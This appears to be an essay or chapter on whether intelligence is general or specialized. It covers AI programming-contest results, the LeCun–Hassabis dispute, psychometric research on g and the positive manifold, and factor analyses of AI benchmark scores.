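Developers can also test whether specialists beat generalists. OpenAI compared the two in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). It adapted o1, a general reasoning model, into a specialist called o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The specialist had extra training on programming problems and a hand-designed procedure for choosing which of its many attempts to submit. OpenAI then tested an early version of o3, a newer general model, without that procedure.

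The table gives each system's estimated rating on CodeForces, a website that hosts programming contests, and its percentile among the people who compete there.

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (general) | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, rejecting answers that fail public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
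| o3 (general) | 2724 | 99.8th |

Specialization raised o1's rating by 541 points. Of these, 134 came from the extra training and the rest from generating many answers and choosing among them. The newer generalist model was then rated 510 points higher than the specialist. If these ratings work like chess ratings, a lead of that size means winning about 95% of the time.

The results on the IOI problems were similar. The specialist competed under the same rules as the students, with ten hours for six problems and up to 50 submissions per problem. It generated 10,000 candidate answers for each part of a problem and scored 213 points out of 600, which put it in the middle of the field. OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems. It generated about 1,000 candidates per problem and scored about 396, above the gold medal threshold of roughly 360.

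The specialist had often generated good answers without identifying them, and would have scored 362 with 10,000 submissions per problem. The newer model was better at checking its own work. It sometimes wrote a slow but simple program and checked its results against those of a faster one, a strategy nobody had designed for it.

This comparison doesn't hold resources fixed. OpenAI trained o3 with significantly more computation than o1 and gives no prices for either system's answers. The smaller number of candidates from o3 is only a rough guide to the computation it used, because each may have taken more than one from o1-ioi. The results show that specialization helped a model of one generation and that the next general model overtook it, but not that a generalist would win with equal resources.

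An earlier comparison, in competitive programming, went the same way. DeepMind built AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2 for programming contests, and both generated up to a million candidate programs per problem before choosing ten to submit. AlphaCode 2 reached the 85th percentile on CodeForces. The general-purpose o1 later reached the 89th, although the percentiles aren't strictly comparable because they come from different sets of contests.

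Contest-specific procedures are still useful. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached a gold-level score on the 2025 IOI problems with gpt-oss-120b, a general model whose parameters anyone can download. They specialized only the procedure around the model. They generated many programs, grouped those that behaved alike, ranked the groups and submitted programs from them in turn.

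### Chess and the cost of a narrow search

Specialized programs have a more lasting advantage in chess. The computer scientist Yann LeCun says people are bad at chess because exploring its huge tree of possible moves takes speed and memory. A chess engine spends nearly all its computation exploring that tree. Suppose an engine examines a million positions per second, while a language model writes 100 tokens per second and needs 50 to consider one position. The language model would examine two positions per second, 500,000 times fewer than the engine. It might judge each position better, but it would have to make up for that difference.

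For software, this weakness may not matter much. A general model that can run programs can also run a chess engine, with a little extra storage and computation, and then play as well as the engine while still being able to write a letter. A person who secretly consulted an engine in a tournament would be cheating, but a company that wanted good moves wouldn't care whether the model or the engine had found them.

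### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, Turing Award winner Yann LeCun said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his argument that the term is meant to describe human intelligence, which he considers highly specialized. He says people are terrible at chess compared with machines, and no robot can yet do what any cat can.

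His best argument, quoted in Fast Company (2025), is that people seem general because they judge themselves by the problems they can imagine. Yes/no functions of 50 yes/no inputs show how many other problems there are. The inputs have 2^50 possible combinations, about 1.1 quadrillion, so storing an arbitrary function takes that many bits. A mind with a trillion bits of memory could store fewer than 1 in 2^(10^15) of these functions, and nobody would notice the ones it couldn't store.

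But almost all of those functions are patternless, like the coin-toss labels that Goldblum and colleagues describe. No mind of that size could learn them, and people would rarely have a reason to want one that did. LeCun's argument shows that human abilities cover a tiny share of all possible problems, but they could cover a much larger share of the problems worth solving.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on the social network X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, a term from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, means acting well in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. He called the brain general in the sense that it can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.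 He said that brains and large AI models are in this respect approximately Turing machines, which are idealized computers with unlimited memory.

Hassabis's best evidence is what people have done with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. He finds it amazing that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747, even if the chess champion Magnus Carlsen may not play perfectly. A mind that could adapt only to the problems of its ancestors would be unlikely to do any of this.

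LeCun and Hassabis disagree mainly about whether to hold resources fixed. With fixed memory and time, people can learn only a small share of all functions, as LeCun says. With unlimited memory and time, those limits disappear, but so do many differences between minds. Even a cheap computer with unlimited memory can run any program, though it can't discover programs for itself. Being like a Turing machine doesn't by itself make something good at learning, so Hassabis needs the evidence from chess and aircraft.

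### The case for specialized AI

LeCun and three colleagues answered Hassabis in a position paper, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that people are not general in either of Hassabis's senses, because real minds have finite time, memory and attention. They say AI developers should aim for excellent specialists, with one AI to fold proteins and a different one to fold laundry.

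They offer no experiments of their own. Their main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which made dramatic gains through a design and training data specific to that task. AlphaFold shows how well a specialist can do, but without a general system trained on a similar budget for comparison, it doesn't show how much worse a generalist would have done.

Their theoretical argument is that a system with finite energy does better by concentrating it on a few tasks than by spreading it over infinitely many, because each task's share would shrink toward zero. They present this as another way to state the no-free-lunch theorem, but the theorem would still hold for a learner with unlimited energy, and the energy argument would not. The energy argument also assumes an infinite list of tasks, but a machine could be better than people at everything they do after learning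 only a finite number.

Different tasks can also require some of the same knowledge. If each of ten jobs takes 8 units of knowledge common to all of them and 2 units of its own, ten specialists need 100 units in total, while one generalist needs 28. If each system is limited to 10 units, a specialist beats a generalist at the specialist's job, but a generalist with 28 units can match all ten specialists. The size of this advantage depends on how much the jobs overlap, and protein folding and laundry may overlap very little.

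Goldfeder and colleagues partly allow for this, saying that a system for both proteins and laundry won't match the protein specialist unless it recovers specialization internally. Some large models already do something like this through *routing*, which passes each input through only some of the parameters. If a system had ten specialized parts of 10 billion parameters each and used one part per answer, it would have to store 100 billion parameters but would need little more computation per answer than one specialist. Its user would see a single system that did all ten jobs. That would confirm what Goldfeder and colleagues say about how to build AI, but it would contradict Kelly's forecast that no one entity will do everything better than people.

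Their own goal for AI, *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, also contradicts that forecast. Such a system could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't. Given time to learn, it could dominate human beings. According to Columbia Engineering, LeCun has said he believes machines can reach human-level intelligence.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose measuring progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks, since nobody can test every skill. But if each of two systems learns some tasks faster than the other, ranking them still requires weighting the tasks. They also leave it to others to define what makes a task useful.

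## Why human test scores rise together

People who score above average on one kind of mental test tend to score above average on other kinds too. The English psychologist Charles Spearman observed this in 1904, and psychologists have continued to find it since. They call the pattern the *positive manifold*. If people usually got better at one ability by getting worse at another, those who did well on a vocabulary test would tend to do badly at arithmetic. The pattern therefore appears to contradict Kelly's premise and to support a single scale, at least for people. But scores can rise together for several reasons, and some of them leave room for tradeoffs.

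### How strong the pattern is

People who score well on one cognitive test tend to score well on others. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, call this pattern, known as the positive manifold, perhaps the most replicated result in psychology. They cite John Carroll, who reanalyzed hundreds of earlier studies in 1993. The correlations are moderate, and Spearman reported an average of 0.47 among 12 tests he gave to 78 children. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of that size means that about two-thirds of the people in the top half on one test are also in the top half on another.

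Most of the early evidence came from Western countries, so the tendency of test scores to rise together might have reflected Western schooling. Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations*, gathered existing test data on 52,340 people in 97 samples from other parts of the world. In 71 of the samples, a single factor was enough to summarize the scores. The strongest factor in each sample accounted for 45.9% of the variation on average, which is also typical of Western samples. They caution that their study can't be used to compare ability between societies, because a test may not work the same way in each.

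*A Demonstration of The Positive Manifold of Cognitive Test Inter-correlations* reports the same pattern in 217 adults in Ecuador who took 11 tests. All 55 correlations between pairs of tests were positive.

### How psychologists calculate g

The *general factor*, or *g*, is a statistical summary of what a large group's scores on all the tests in a battery have in common. The battery might include tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and mental rotation (imagining how a shape looks from another angle).

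1. A researcher calculates the correlation between each pair of tests. Say it is 0.56 for vocabulary and arithmetic, 0.48 for vocabulary and rotation, and 0.42 for arithmetic and rotation.
2. The researcher looks for one number per test, its *g loading*, so that multiplying two loadings gives the correlation between those tests. The answer here is 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for rotation.
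3. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in that test that g accounts for. The shares are 64%, 49% and 36%, or about 50% on average.
4. To estimate one person's g, the researcher takes a weighted average of that person's scores and gives more weight to tests with higher loadings.

With more tests, g alone rarely accounts for every correlation. Vocabulary and reading comprehension, for example, correlate more strongly with each other than with mental rotation. In 1938 Louis Thurstone proposed replacing g with several independent abilities, but these turned out to correlate as well. Most models now include both g and broader abilities such as verbal and spatial ability. According to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021), g typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in intelligence tests, so two people with the same g can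 still score very differently on individual tests.

Kovacs and Conway explain that when all the correlations in a battery of tests are positive, it is mathematically certain that a researcher can extract a general factor, g, that correlates positively with every test. Finding g therefore doesn't show that something in the brain makes people good at every test, and it adds no evidence about causes beyond the positive correlations themselves.

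g also describes differences between people, not a process inside one person. Kovacs and Conway imagine the last survivor of a meteor strike, who could still think but would have no g, because there would be nobody left to differ from.

### A common cause

Spearman proposed that people differ in a kind of mental energy that they use for every task. Later researchers have suggested brain size, the efficiency of nerve cells, working memory and the speed of mental processing, which correlates with intelligence scores. If one such resource helps with every test, people who have more of it will tend to score higher on all of them.

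Nobody has found a resource that accounts for most of g. Kovacs and Conway call the condition of white matter, the wiring that connects brain regions, a promising candidate, but it explains only about 10% of the variation in g.

They also argue that people don't use one general ability for every test. Damage to one part of the brain can impair spatial ability and leave verbal ability intact, and damage to another part can do the reverse. If people used the same ability for both, either injury should impair both. Average scores have also risen unevenly over time, by as much as 15 IQ points per generation on some reasoning tests but only 2 or 3 points in half a century on tests such as vocabulary and mental arithmetic.

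This evidence counts strongly against a single ability used in every test, but less strongly against a common influence on separate abilities. For example, good nutrition in childhood might strengthen many parts of the brain, and a later injury could still damage only one of them. Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of g, saw it roughly as a common influence of this kind. He denied that g was a mental process and suggested that it reflected differences in the speed of mental operations.

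### Abilities that help each other

Test scores could also rise together because each ability helps the others develop. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues call this explanation *mutualism* in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006). For example, a child with a better short-term memory can develop better strategies for solving problems, and better strategies make memory more efficient.

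They borrowed the mathematics from biology, where similar equations describe how species in a lake affect each other. Each ability grows until it reaches a stable level:

Final level of an ability = its own limit + the sum of (strength of help × final level) over all the other abilities

An ability's own limit is the level it would reach without help from other abilities. In the main simulation there are 16 abilities, each with an average limit of 3, and every ability helps every other with a strength of 0.05. The average final level is 12, which is the limit of 3 plus 9 (15 × 0.05 × 12) from the other 15 abilities.

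Suppose one person has a limit of 4 for memory and average limits for everything else. By the same formula, memory ends up about 1.14 higher than average, and the advantage spreads to the other 15 abilities, each of which ends up about 0.19 higher.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people under different assumptions:

| Limits on the 16 abilities | Help between abilities | Correlations between final levels |
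|---|---|---|
| Independent | None | Close to 0 |
| Correlated at 0.5 | None | About 0.5 |
| Independent | Every ability helps every other | About 0.5 |

The second row represents a common cause and the third represents mutualism. A single general factor fits the simulated scores in both, but in the third row no single quantity makes some people better at everything. One person may have a high g because of an excellent memory, and another because of a talent for language.

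The model also allows some tradeoffs. Van der Maas and colleagues note that the time it takes to become an expert at chess may prevent someone from specializing in anything else. When they varied the strength of the links at random, so that about a fifth were harmful rather than helpful, the average correlation stayed roughly the same. Some abilities could therefore hinder each other directly even in a population where nearly all test scores rise together.

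Mutualism also fits the finding that test scores predict later scores poorly in early childhood and better at older ages. In a 1949 study, scores from the first three years of life had essentially no correlation with scores at 18, but scores from about age 11 onward predicted them well. In the model, a person's starting levels don't affect the final ones, so scores are poor predictors until the limits and the links between abilities have had time to take effect.

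### Tests that share processes

Kovacs and Conway attribute the positive correlations between test scores, known as the positive manifold, to overlap between the mental processes that different tests require. The idea goes back to Godfrey Thomson, who argued against Spearman in 1916 that each test draws on a sample of many small mental components, so two tests correlate if their samples overlap.

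Suppose there are three independent mental processes, and each of three tests uses two of them. Vocabulary uses the first and second, arithmetic the second and third, and mental rotation the first and third. Every pair of tests shares one process. If each score is the sum of a person's strengths in the two processes the test uses, and people vary equally in all three processes, the correlation between any two tests is 0.5. Factor analysis would then produce a general factor even though no process contributes to all three tests.

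Thomson didn't specify what his components were. In *process overlap theory*, the widely shared components are *executive processes*, which include keeping a goal in mind, ignoring distractions and resisting an obvious but wrong response. Tests also require more specialized processes, such as verbal or spatial ones, that fewer tests share. This would explain why verbal tests correlate more strongly with each other than with spatial tests.

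The theory also has a rule for how processes combine. Within one domain, a strong process can make up for a weak one. Across domains, it can't:

Chance of solving a problem = chance of meeting its executive demands × chance of meeting its specialized demands

If a person has a 50% chance of meeting a spatial puzzle's executive demands and a 90% chance of meeting its spatial demands, they solve it 45% of the time. Raising the spatial chance to 99% would lift this only to about 50%. Weak executive processes therefore limit a person's scores on many tests at once, so those scores rise or fall together.

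Conway and colleagues acknowledge that process overlap theory doesn't yet specify which executive processes matter or how they are related. If these processes all depended on one underlying resource, process overlap would look much like a common cause.

### How to tell the explanations apart

More data of the usual kind, in which many people take many tests once, won't settle why scores rise together. Kovacs and Conway cite a mathematical proof that such data can't distinguish Thomson's kind of explanation from a common cause. Van der Maas and colleagues show that some versions of mutualism predict exactly the same correlations as a model with one general factor.

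Training experiments would be more informative because the explanations predict different results when an intervention directly changes only one ability. For example, researchers could give intensive vocabulary lessons to a randomly chosen half of a group of children.

- If abilities rise together only because of a common cause, the lessons should improve vocabulary and little else, unless they also affect the common cause.
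- Under mutualism, the children's other abilities should gradually improve as well, because a better vocabulary helps them to develop.
- Under process overlap, improvement should spread only to tests that use the processes that the lessons trained. Lessons that trained executive processes should help with many kinds of test, and lessons that only taught words should help with few.

Researchers could also redesign the tests so that people have less need to hold goals in mind and ignore distractions. Process overlap predicts that the correlations between verbal and spatial tests would then shrink. Mutualism gives no particular reason to expect this, because the abilities would already have strengthened each other during childhood. The explanations may all be partly true, which would make each of these results harder to interpret.

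### How a tradeoff can hide behind a positive correlation

None of the three explanations rules out a tradeoff between abilities. Del Giudice and Crespi describe tradeoffs as ubiquitous in cognition, and biologists had a similar puzzle long before them. An animal can't use the same energy for both laying eggs and its own survival, yet animals that lay more eggs often live longer. In 1986 the biologists Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong explained in *The American Naturalist* that some animals get more food than others, so they can put more energy into both.

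Household spending works the same way. A family can't spend the same dollar on rent and travel, but rich families tend to spend more on both.

Applied to minds, the model gives each person a total amount of resources, R. The person puts a share p into mathematics and the rest into verbal ability:

- Mathematics = R × p
- Verbal ability = R × (1 − p)

For any one person, every unit that goes to mathematics is a unit less for verbal ability. But someone with more units can score higher in both. A person who has 120 units and puts 45% of them into mathematics scores 54 in mathematics and 66 in verbal ability, while a person who splits 100 units evenly scores 50 in each. The first person scores higher in mathematics despite putting a smaller share of their units into it.

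The pattern researchers see across a population depends on how much people differ in R compared with p. Suppose R averages 100, p averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the two are independent.

| Standard deviation of R | Correlation between mathematics and verbal ability |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.60 |
| 10 | About 0 |
| 15 | +0.38 |

The tradeoff is equally strict in every row. The correlation is positive when people differ proportionally more in how much they have (R) than in how they divide it (p). In this example p varies by 10% of its average, so the correlation changes sign when R also varies by about 10% of its average.

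The positive manifold therefore can't refute the claim that abilities trade off within each person. It shows that, among people, any such tradeoffs are too weak to outweigh whatever makes some people better at most tests. The model doesn't show that a tradeoff exists, either, because a correlation of +0.38 could also come from a population in which nobody gave up one ability for another. To find out whether a tradeoff exists, researchers would have to compare people who have the same resources.

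### Mathematical and verbal ability with g held fixed

Psychologists can't measure R directly, but they have tried to get close by holding g fixed. Thomas Coyle reviews this research in *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria* (2018). He uses two main methods. In one, he removes the part of a person's mathematics test score that g predicts and studies what is left, which he calls a *residual*. In the other, he subtracts a person's verbal score from their mathematics score to get their *ability tilt*.

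Coyle and colleagues applied the first method to a large sample of young Americans who had taken college admissions tests and 12 tests that the US armed forces use. Mathematics residuals from the admissions tests had an average relationship of +0.29 with mathematical ability on the armed forces tests and −0.32 with verbal ability. For the verbal residuals, the averages were +0.29 with verbal ability and −0.25 with mathematical ability.

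Other researchers have found similar patterns. In about 175,000 English schoolchildren, higher verbal residuals were associated with lower mathematics scores, and higher mathematics residuals with lower verbal scores. In a study of 436 people, many of them twins who had grown up apart, verbal residuals had an average correlation of −0.55 with residuals for spatial ability and mental rotation.

Tilt also predicts what people go on to do. One long-running study followed children who scored in the top 1% on a college admissions test at about age 12. Those who were better at mathematics than at verbal tasks were more likely to earn science degrees and patents, and those with the opposite tilt were more likely to earn humanities degrees and publish books. Coyle, Purcell and colleagues (2014), in *Ability Tilt on the SAT and ACT Predicts Specific Abilities*, examined how tilt relates to college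 subjects in a more ordinary sample.

Coyle interprets these results with *investment theory*. People have limited time, so a student who spends more of it on mathematics gets better at mathematics and falls behind in verbal subjects. In terms of the biological model, g is close to R and tilt reflects p.

### Why removing g produces negative correlations

Some of these negative results would appear even if there were no tradeoffs between abilities. Suppose a student scores 70 in mathematics and 50 in verbal ability. The average is 60, so the residuals are +10 and −10. With only two tests, the residuals are always exact opposites, so their correlation across people is −1 whatever the cause of the scores.

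Subtracting each person's average from their test scores makes the residuals correlate negatively, and this effect shrinks with more tests but doesn't vanish. If all the tests correlate equally with each other, the residuals correlate at −1/(k − 1), where k is the number of tests. That is −0.33 for 4 tests and −0.09 for 12. Coyle estimated g with a more sophisticated method, so these figures don't translate directly to his results. But he estimated it from four abilities, two of which were mathematical and verbal, and his negative relationships of −0.25 and −0.32 are no stronger than the correlation that subtraction alone would produce with four tests.

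Tilt scores have a similar problem. When scores are on the same scale, the correlation between a tilt and some third test is

When mathematics and verbal scores are standardized, the correlation between a third test and the difference between them (mathematics minus verbal) is (correlation of mathematics with the third test − correlation of verbal ability with it) / √(2 − 2 × correlation of mathematics with verbal ability).

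Suppose mathematics and verbal scores correlate at 0.7, and a second mathematics test correlates at 0.8 with the first and at 0.6 with the verbal test. The tilt toward mathematics, meaning the standardized mathematics score minus the standardized verbal score, then correlates at +0.26 with the second mathematics test. It correlates at −0.26 with a second verbal test that correlates at 0.8 with the first verbal test and at 0.6 with the first mathematics test. A researcher who saw only the −0.26 might conclude that mathematical strength comes at the expense of verbal ability, although people who are good at one are usually good at the other.

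Sorjonen, Nilsonne and colleagues (2022) raised this objection in *Spurious Correlations in Research on Ability Tilt*, using the same American survey as Coyle. *Spurious correlations in research on the effects of specific cognitive abilities* extends the objection to residuals. Coyle's approach adjusts for g twice, once to calculate a residual and again to estimate what the residual predicts. Simulations show that adjusting twice can by itself create negative relationships.

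Other researchers have defended tilt because adding it to one of the two scores improves predictions. Sorjonen, Melin and Nilsonne reply in *Still spurious* that this is no evidence for tilt, because the improvement comes from the other score. For example, a student's mathematics score and tilt are enough to calculate the verbal score.

The same caution applies to genetic correlations between abilities. According to one discussion of *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability*, these are as low as −0.79 once g is removed, but this is largely a mathematical consequence of removing it.

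These objections don't refute investment theory, and tilt may still be a convenient way to describe a student's strengths. But a study that measures people once can't show how much improving one ability lowers another. Following people as they train is better, as Woollett and Maguire did with London taxi drivers. Researchers could go further by randomly assigning students to spend an extra hour a day on mathematics. If their verbal scores then fell behind those of students who kept the usual timetable, that would be evidence of a tradeoff, and the size of the gap would show how steep it is.

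### Weaker correlations at high ability

Spearman noticed that test scores correlate less strongly among abler people. The average correlation between his 12 tests was 0.47 among ordinary children but 0.78 among 22 children whom psychologists of the time called "defective". He compared this to the law of diminishing returns in economics. Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, combined 408 studies from 106 articles published over a century and confirmed that correlations between tests generally fall as ability rises, as do the tests' g loadings.

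Process overlap offers a possible mechanism. For example, two people might each have a 90% chance of meeting the specialized demands of a verbal problem and a 60% chance for a spatial one. If the first has a 30% chance of meeting the executive demands, that person solves 27% of the verbal problems and 18% of the spatial ones. If the second has a 95% chance, that person solves about 86% and 57%. The same specialized strengths therefore produce a 9-point gap between the first person's verbal and spatial scores and a gap of about 29 points for the second.

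The way researchers choose their samples can also weaken a correlation. Students at a university that admits only people with high total scores differ less in their totals. Among them, better mathematicians might be worse writers, even though the two abilities rise together in the general population. In the biological model, reducing the standard deviation of R from 15 to 5 changes the correlation from +0.38 to −0.60 without changing how anyone divides their resources. Studies of diminishing returns have to separate this sampling effect from a real change in how abilities relate.

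Coyle, Minnigh and colleagues (2025), in *Tilt Increases at Higher Ability Levels*, report that the gap between mathematical and verbal scores also widens as g rises, whichever score is higher. So one number describes an exceptional person less well than an average one, and two brilliant people are more likely than two average people to each outscore the other on something. This gives some support to Kelly's doubts about ranking people at the top of the human range. But Blum and Holling found that correlations between abilities weaken as ability rises, not that they turn negative, and a person's scores can become more uneven while all of them rise.

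## Strengths and weaknesses of current AI models

AI models take far more tests than people do. Developers and independent organizations run each new model on dozens of *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Researchers can use the scores to look for the pattern that psychologists find in people, where those who do well on one test tend to do well on others. Models show this pattern more strongly than people do. But models released at about the same time by rival companies still outscore each other on different tests, as Kelly would expect.

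### One large factor

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, collected scores on 12 tests from a public website. Many of the 3,862 models listed were slight variations on others, so they kept only 591 reasonably distinct ones. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation. They had also expected four narrower abilities but found only one, which combined knowledge and reading.

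The tests account for part of the difference between models and people. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so its scores contain little random error, and random error weakens correlations. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. None of the 12 tests measured spatial ability, and adding one that did would probably have weakened the general factor.

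Later studies used newer models and other benchmarks. They include *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), and *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (October 2026).

| Study | Models | Benchmarks or metrics | Variation in the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
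| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* | 14 | 950 | 80% |

Zhu's study is the most careful of these because Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis. The scores come from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard on 6 July 2026. Of 421 model configurations with enough scores to include, 96 had results on all 12 benchmarks. Some configurations are the same model at different effort settings, so the sample contains fewer distinct models than configurations. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks that require a model to use tools, and they didn't form a separate factor.

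Other researchers have found more than one factor. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) identified three across 29 models and 27 tasks, and *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) identified eight across 60 models and 44 benchmarks. Zhu attributes much of the disagreement to researchers' different rules for deciding how many factors to keep. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes some of it to the tests, since psychologists spent decades assembling test batteries that cover most of human ability and nobody has done the same for AI.

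Models can have uneven abilities even when a single factor dominates the differences in their scores. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) reports that most academic subjects lie close to a common direction, but that mathematics and physics depart from it. *ReLE* (2026), a study of Chinese models, concludes that performance in one area, such as language, is a poor guide to performance in another, such as reasoning. The systems it classes as multi-agent scored 74.8 on tool use and 64.9 on law and public administration, while commercial models scored 62.4 and 69.2. The two groups' overall scores were almost equal, at 69.1 and 69.4.

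### A second factor that separates developers

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), by the research organization Epoch AI, examines what remains after the general factor. It covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The largest component accounted for about half of the variation in scores and gave every benchmark a positive weight. That share is lower than the ones in the table, perhaps because the benchmarks were more varied and included video and computer use. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models.

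The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. It had positive weights on tasks in which a model operates software over many steps, and negative weights on video understanding, visual physics and the hardest mathematics problems. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 at the bottom.

Models from that period differed mainly in how good they were overall, and to a smaller extent in whether their strengths were more like those of Anthropic's models or OpenAI's.

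### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI also publishes a single score for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind this *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the method assumes that

Expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how fast scores rise around that point. Ho and colleagues fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. GPT-4o's estimated capability was 1.77 and GPT-5's was 2.65. The table shows the formula's predictions for three invented benchmarks with a slope of 3.

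| Difficulty | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 99.8% |
| 2.2 | 22% | 79% |
| 3.5 | 0.6% | 7% |

Only the middle benchmark clearly separates the two models. Easy benchmarks stop being informative as models improve, and developers rarely run new models on them. The formula can still compare an old model with a new one through a third model that shares a test with each. If GPT-4 and GPT-4o have both taken an easier test, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 have both taken a harder one, all three can go on the same scale.

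Epoch AI scales its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. By June 2026 the index combined 41 benchmarks, and a model needs scores on at least four of them to be included. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a gain of 10 points is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of each interval depends on the assumptions of the statistical model, as it does with IQ. Bostrom's claim that the distance from village idiot to Einstein is short requires intervals whose size doesn't depend on such assumptions, and this index doesn't provide them.

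The method also can't represent two models that beat each other on different tests. Because every slope is positive, the model with the higher C has the higher expected score on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number doesn't really capture a model's abilities. The exceptions appear as prediction errors. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. On GeoBench, a test that involves images, Google's Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

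Those errors are usually moderate. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula accounts for 71% of the variation on average. In Zhu's data, the average of a model's other scores predicted 77% of the variation in its results on the professional and tool-use benchmarks. Using three factors instead of one raised this to 81%, but one factor did better than three when Zhu switched to a different family of prediction methods, which fitted the data worse. Epoch AI now publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity alongside the general one.

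### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5

The scores below show such exceptions in two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The models could use tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. The last three rows come from OpenAI's launch table, as reproduced in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
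|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 62.7% | 30.2% |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 67.0 | 61.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | 63.6% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61.2 | 63.1 |

Astra is ahead of Opus 5 on the ARC-AGI-3 games and on coding, while Opus 5 is ahead on the exam and on the general index, which combines several tests. The exam result is more credible because OpenAI published it against its own interest.

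Vellum, a company that sells tools for building AI applications, compares Opus 5's 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 with 99.9% for Astra. Astra got that score on the Provider Adapter harness, so the fair comparison is with its 62.7%. A dominance test counts any lead, however small, so a different choice of tools on the exam could create or remove a crossing. A weighted average of the percentages on these two tests alone would put Astra first unless ARC-AGI-3 had less than about 16% of the weight.

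Among OpenAI's own models, however, Astra beats GPT-5.6 Sol, from two months earlier, on all three measures compared here. Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and Astra's lead on the general index is only 61.2 to 60.9. Techzine's *GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI’s answer to Fable, begins rolling out* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and Sol 78.5%.

The expected gap is much larger between current models and those from two years earlier, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither Humanity's Last Exam nor ARC-AGI-3 existed in mid-2024, so this estimate relies on trends in older benchmarks. In Krakauer's data, scores rose with release date by between 9 percentage points a year on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 34 points a year on MATH, a set of competition problems. At those rates, a model released two years later would score 18 points higher on MMLU and 68 points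 higher on MATH, unless it reached the maximum of 100% first.

The index leads to the same expectation. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain about 0.55 units of capability a year, or 1.1 in two years, while the ten best models of late 2025 were all within about 0.2 of each other. A company's particular strengths can easily reverse a gap of 0.2 on some tests, but rarely a gap of 1.1. Epoch AI says that models far apart in time rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. This is still an expectation, and showing that Astra or Opus 5 dominates a particular older model would require running both on the same tests.

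The comparison between Astra and Opus 5 may also soon be out of date. OpenAI's GPT-6.2, which later reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3, would only need to score above 63.6% on the exam to beat Opus 5 on both tests.

### Why models' scores rise together

AI models differ greatly in size, and larger ones can score higher on most tests, just as rich families can spend more on both rent and travel. The models Ilić and Gignac studied ranged from about 100 million parameters to more than 80 billion. The number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, which rose most steeply below about 10 billion parameters.

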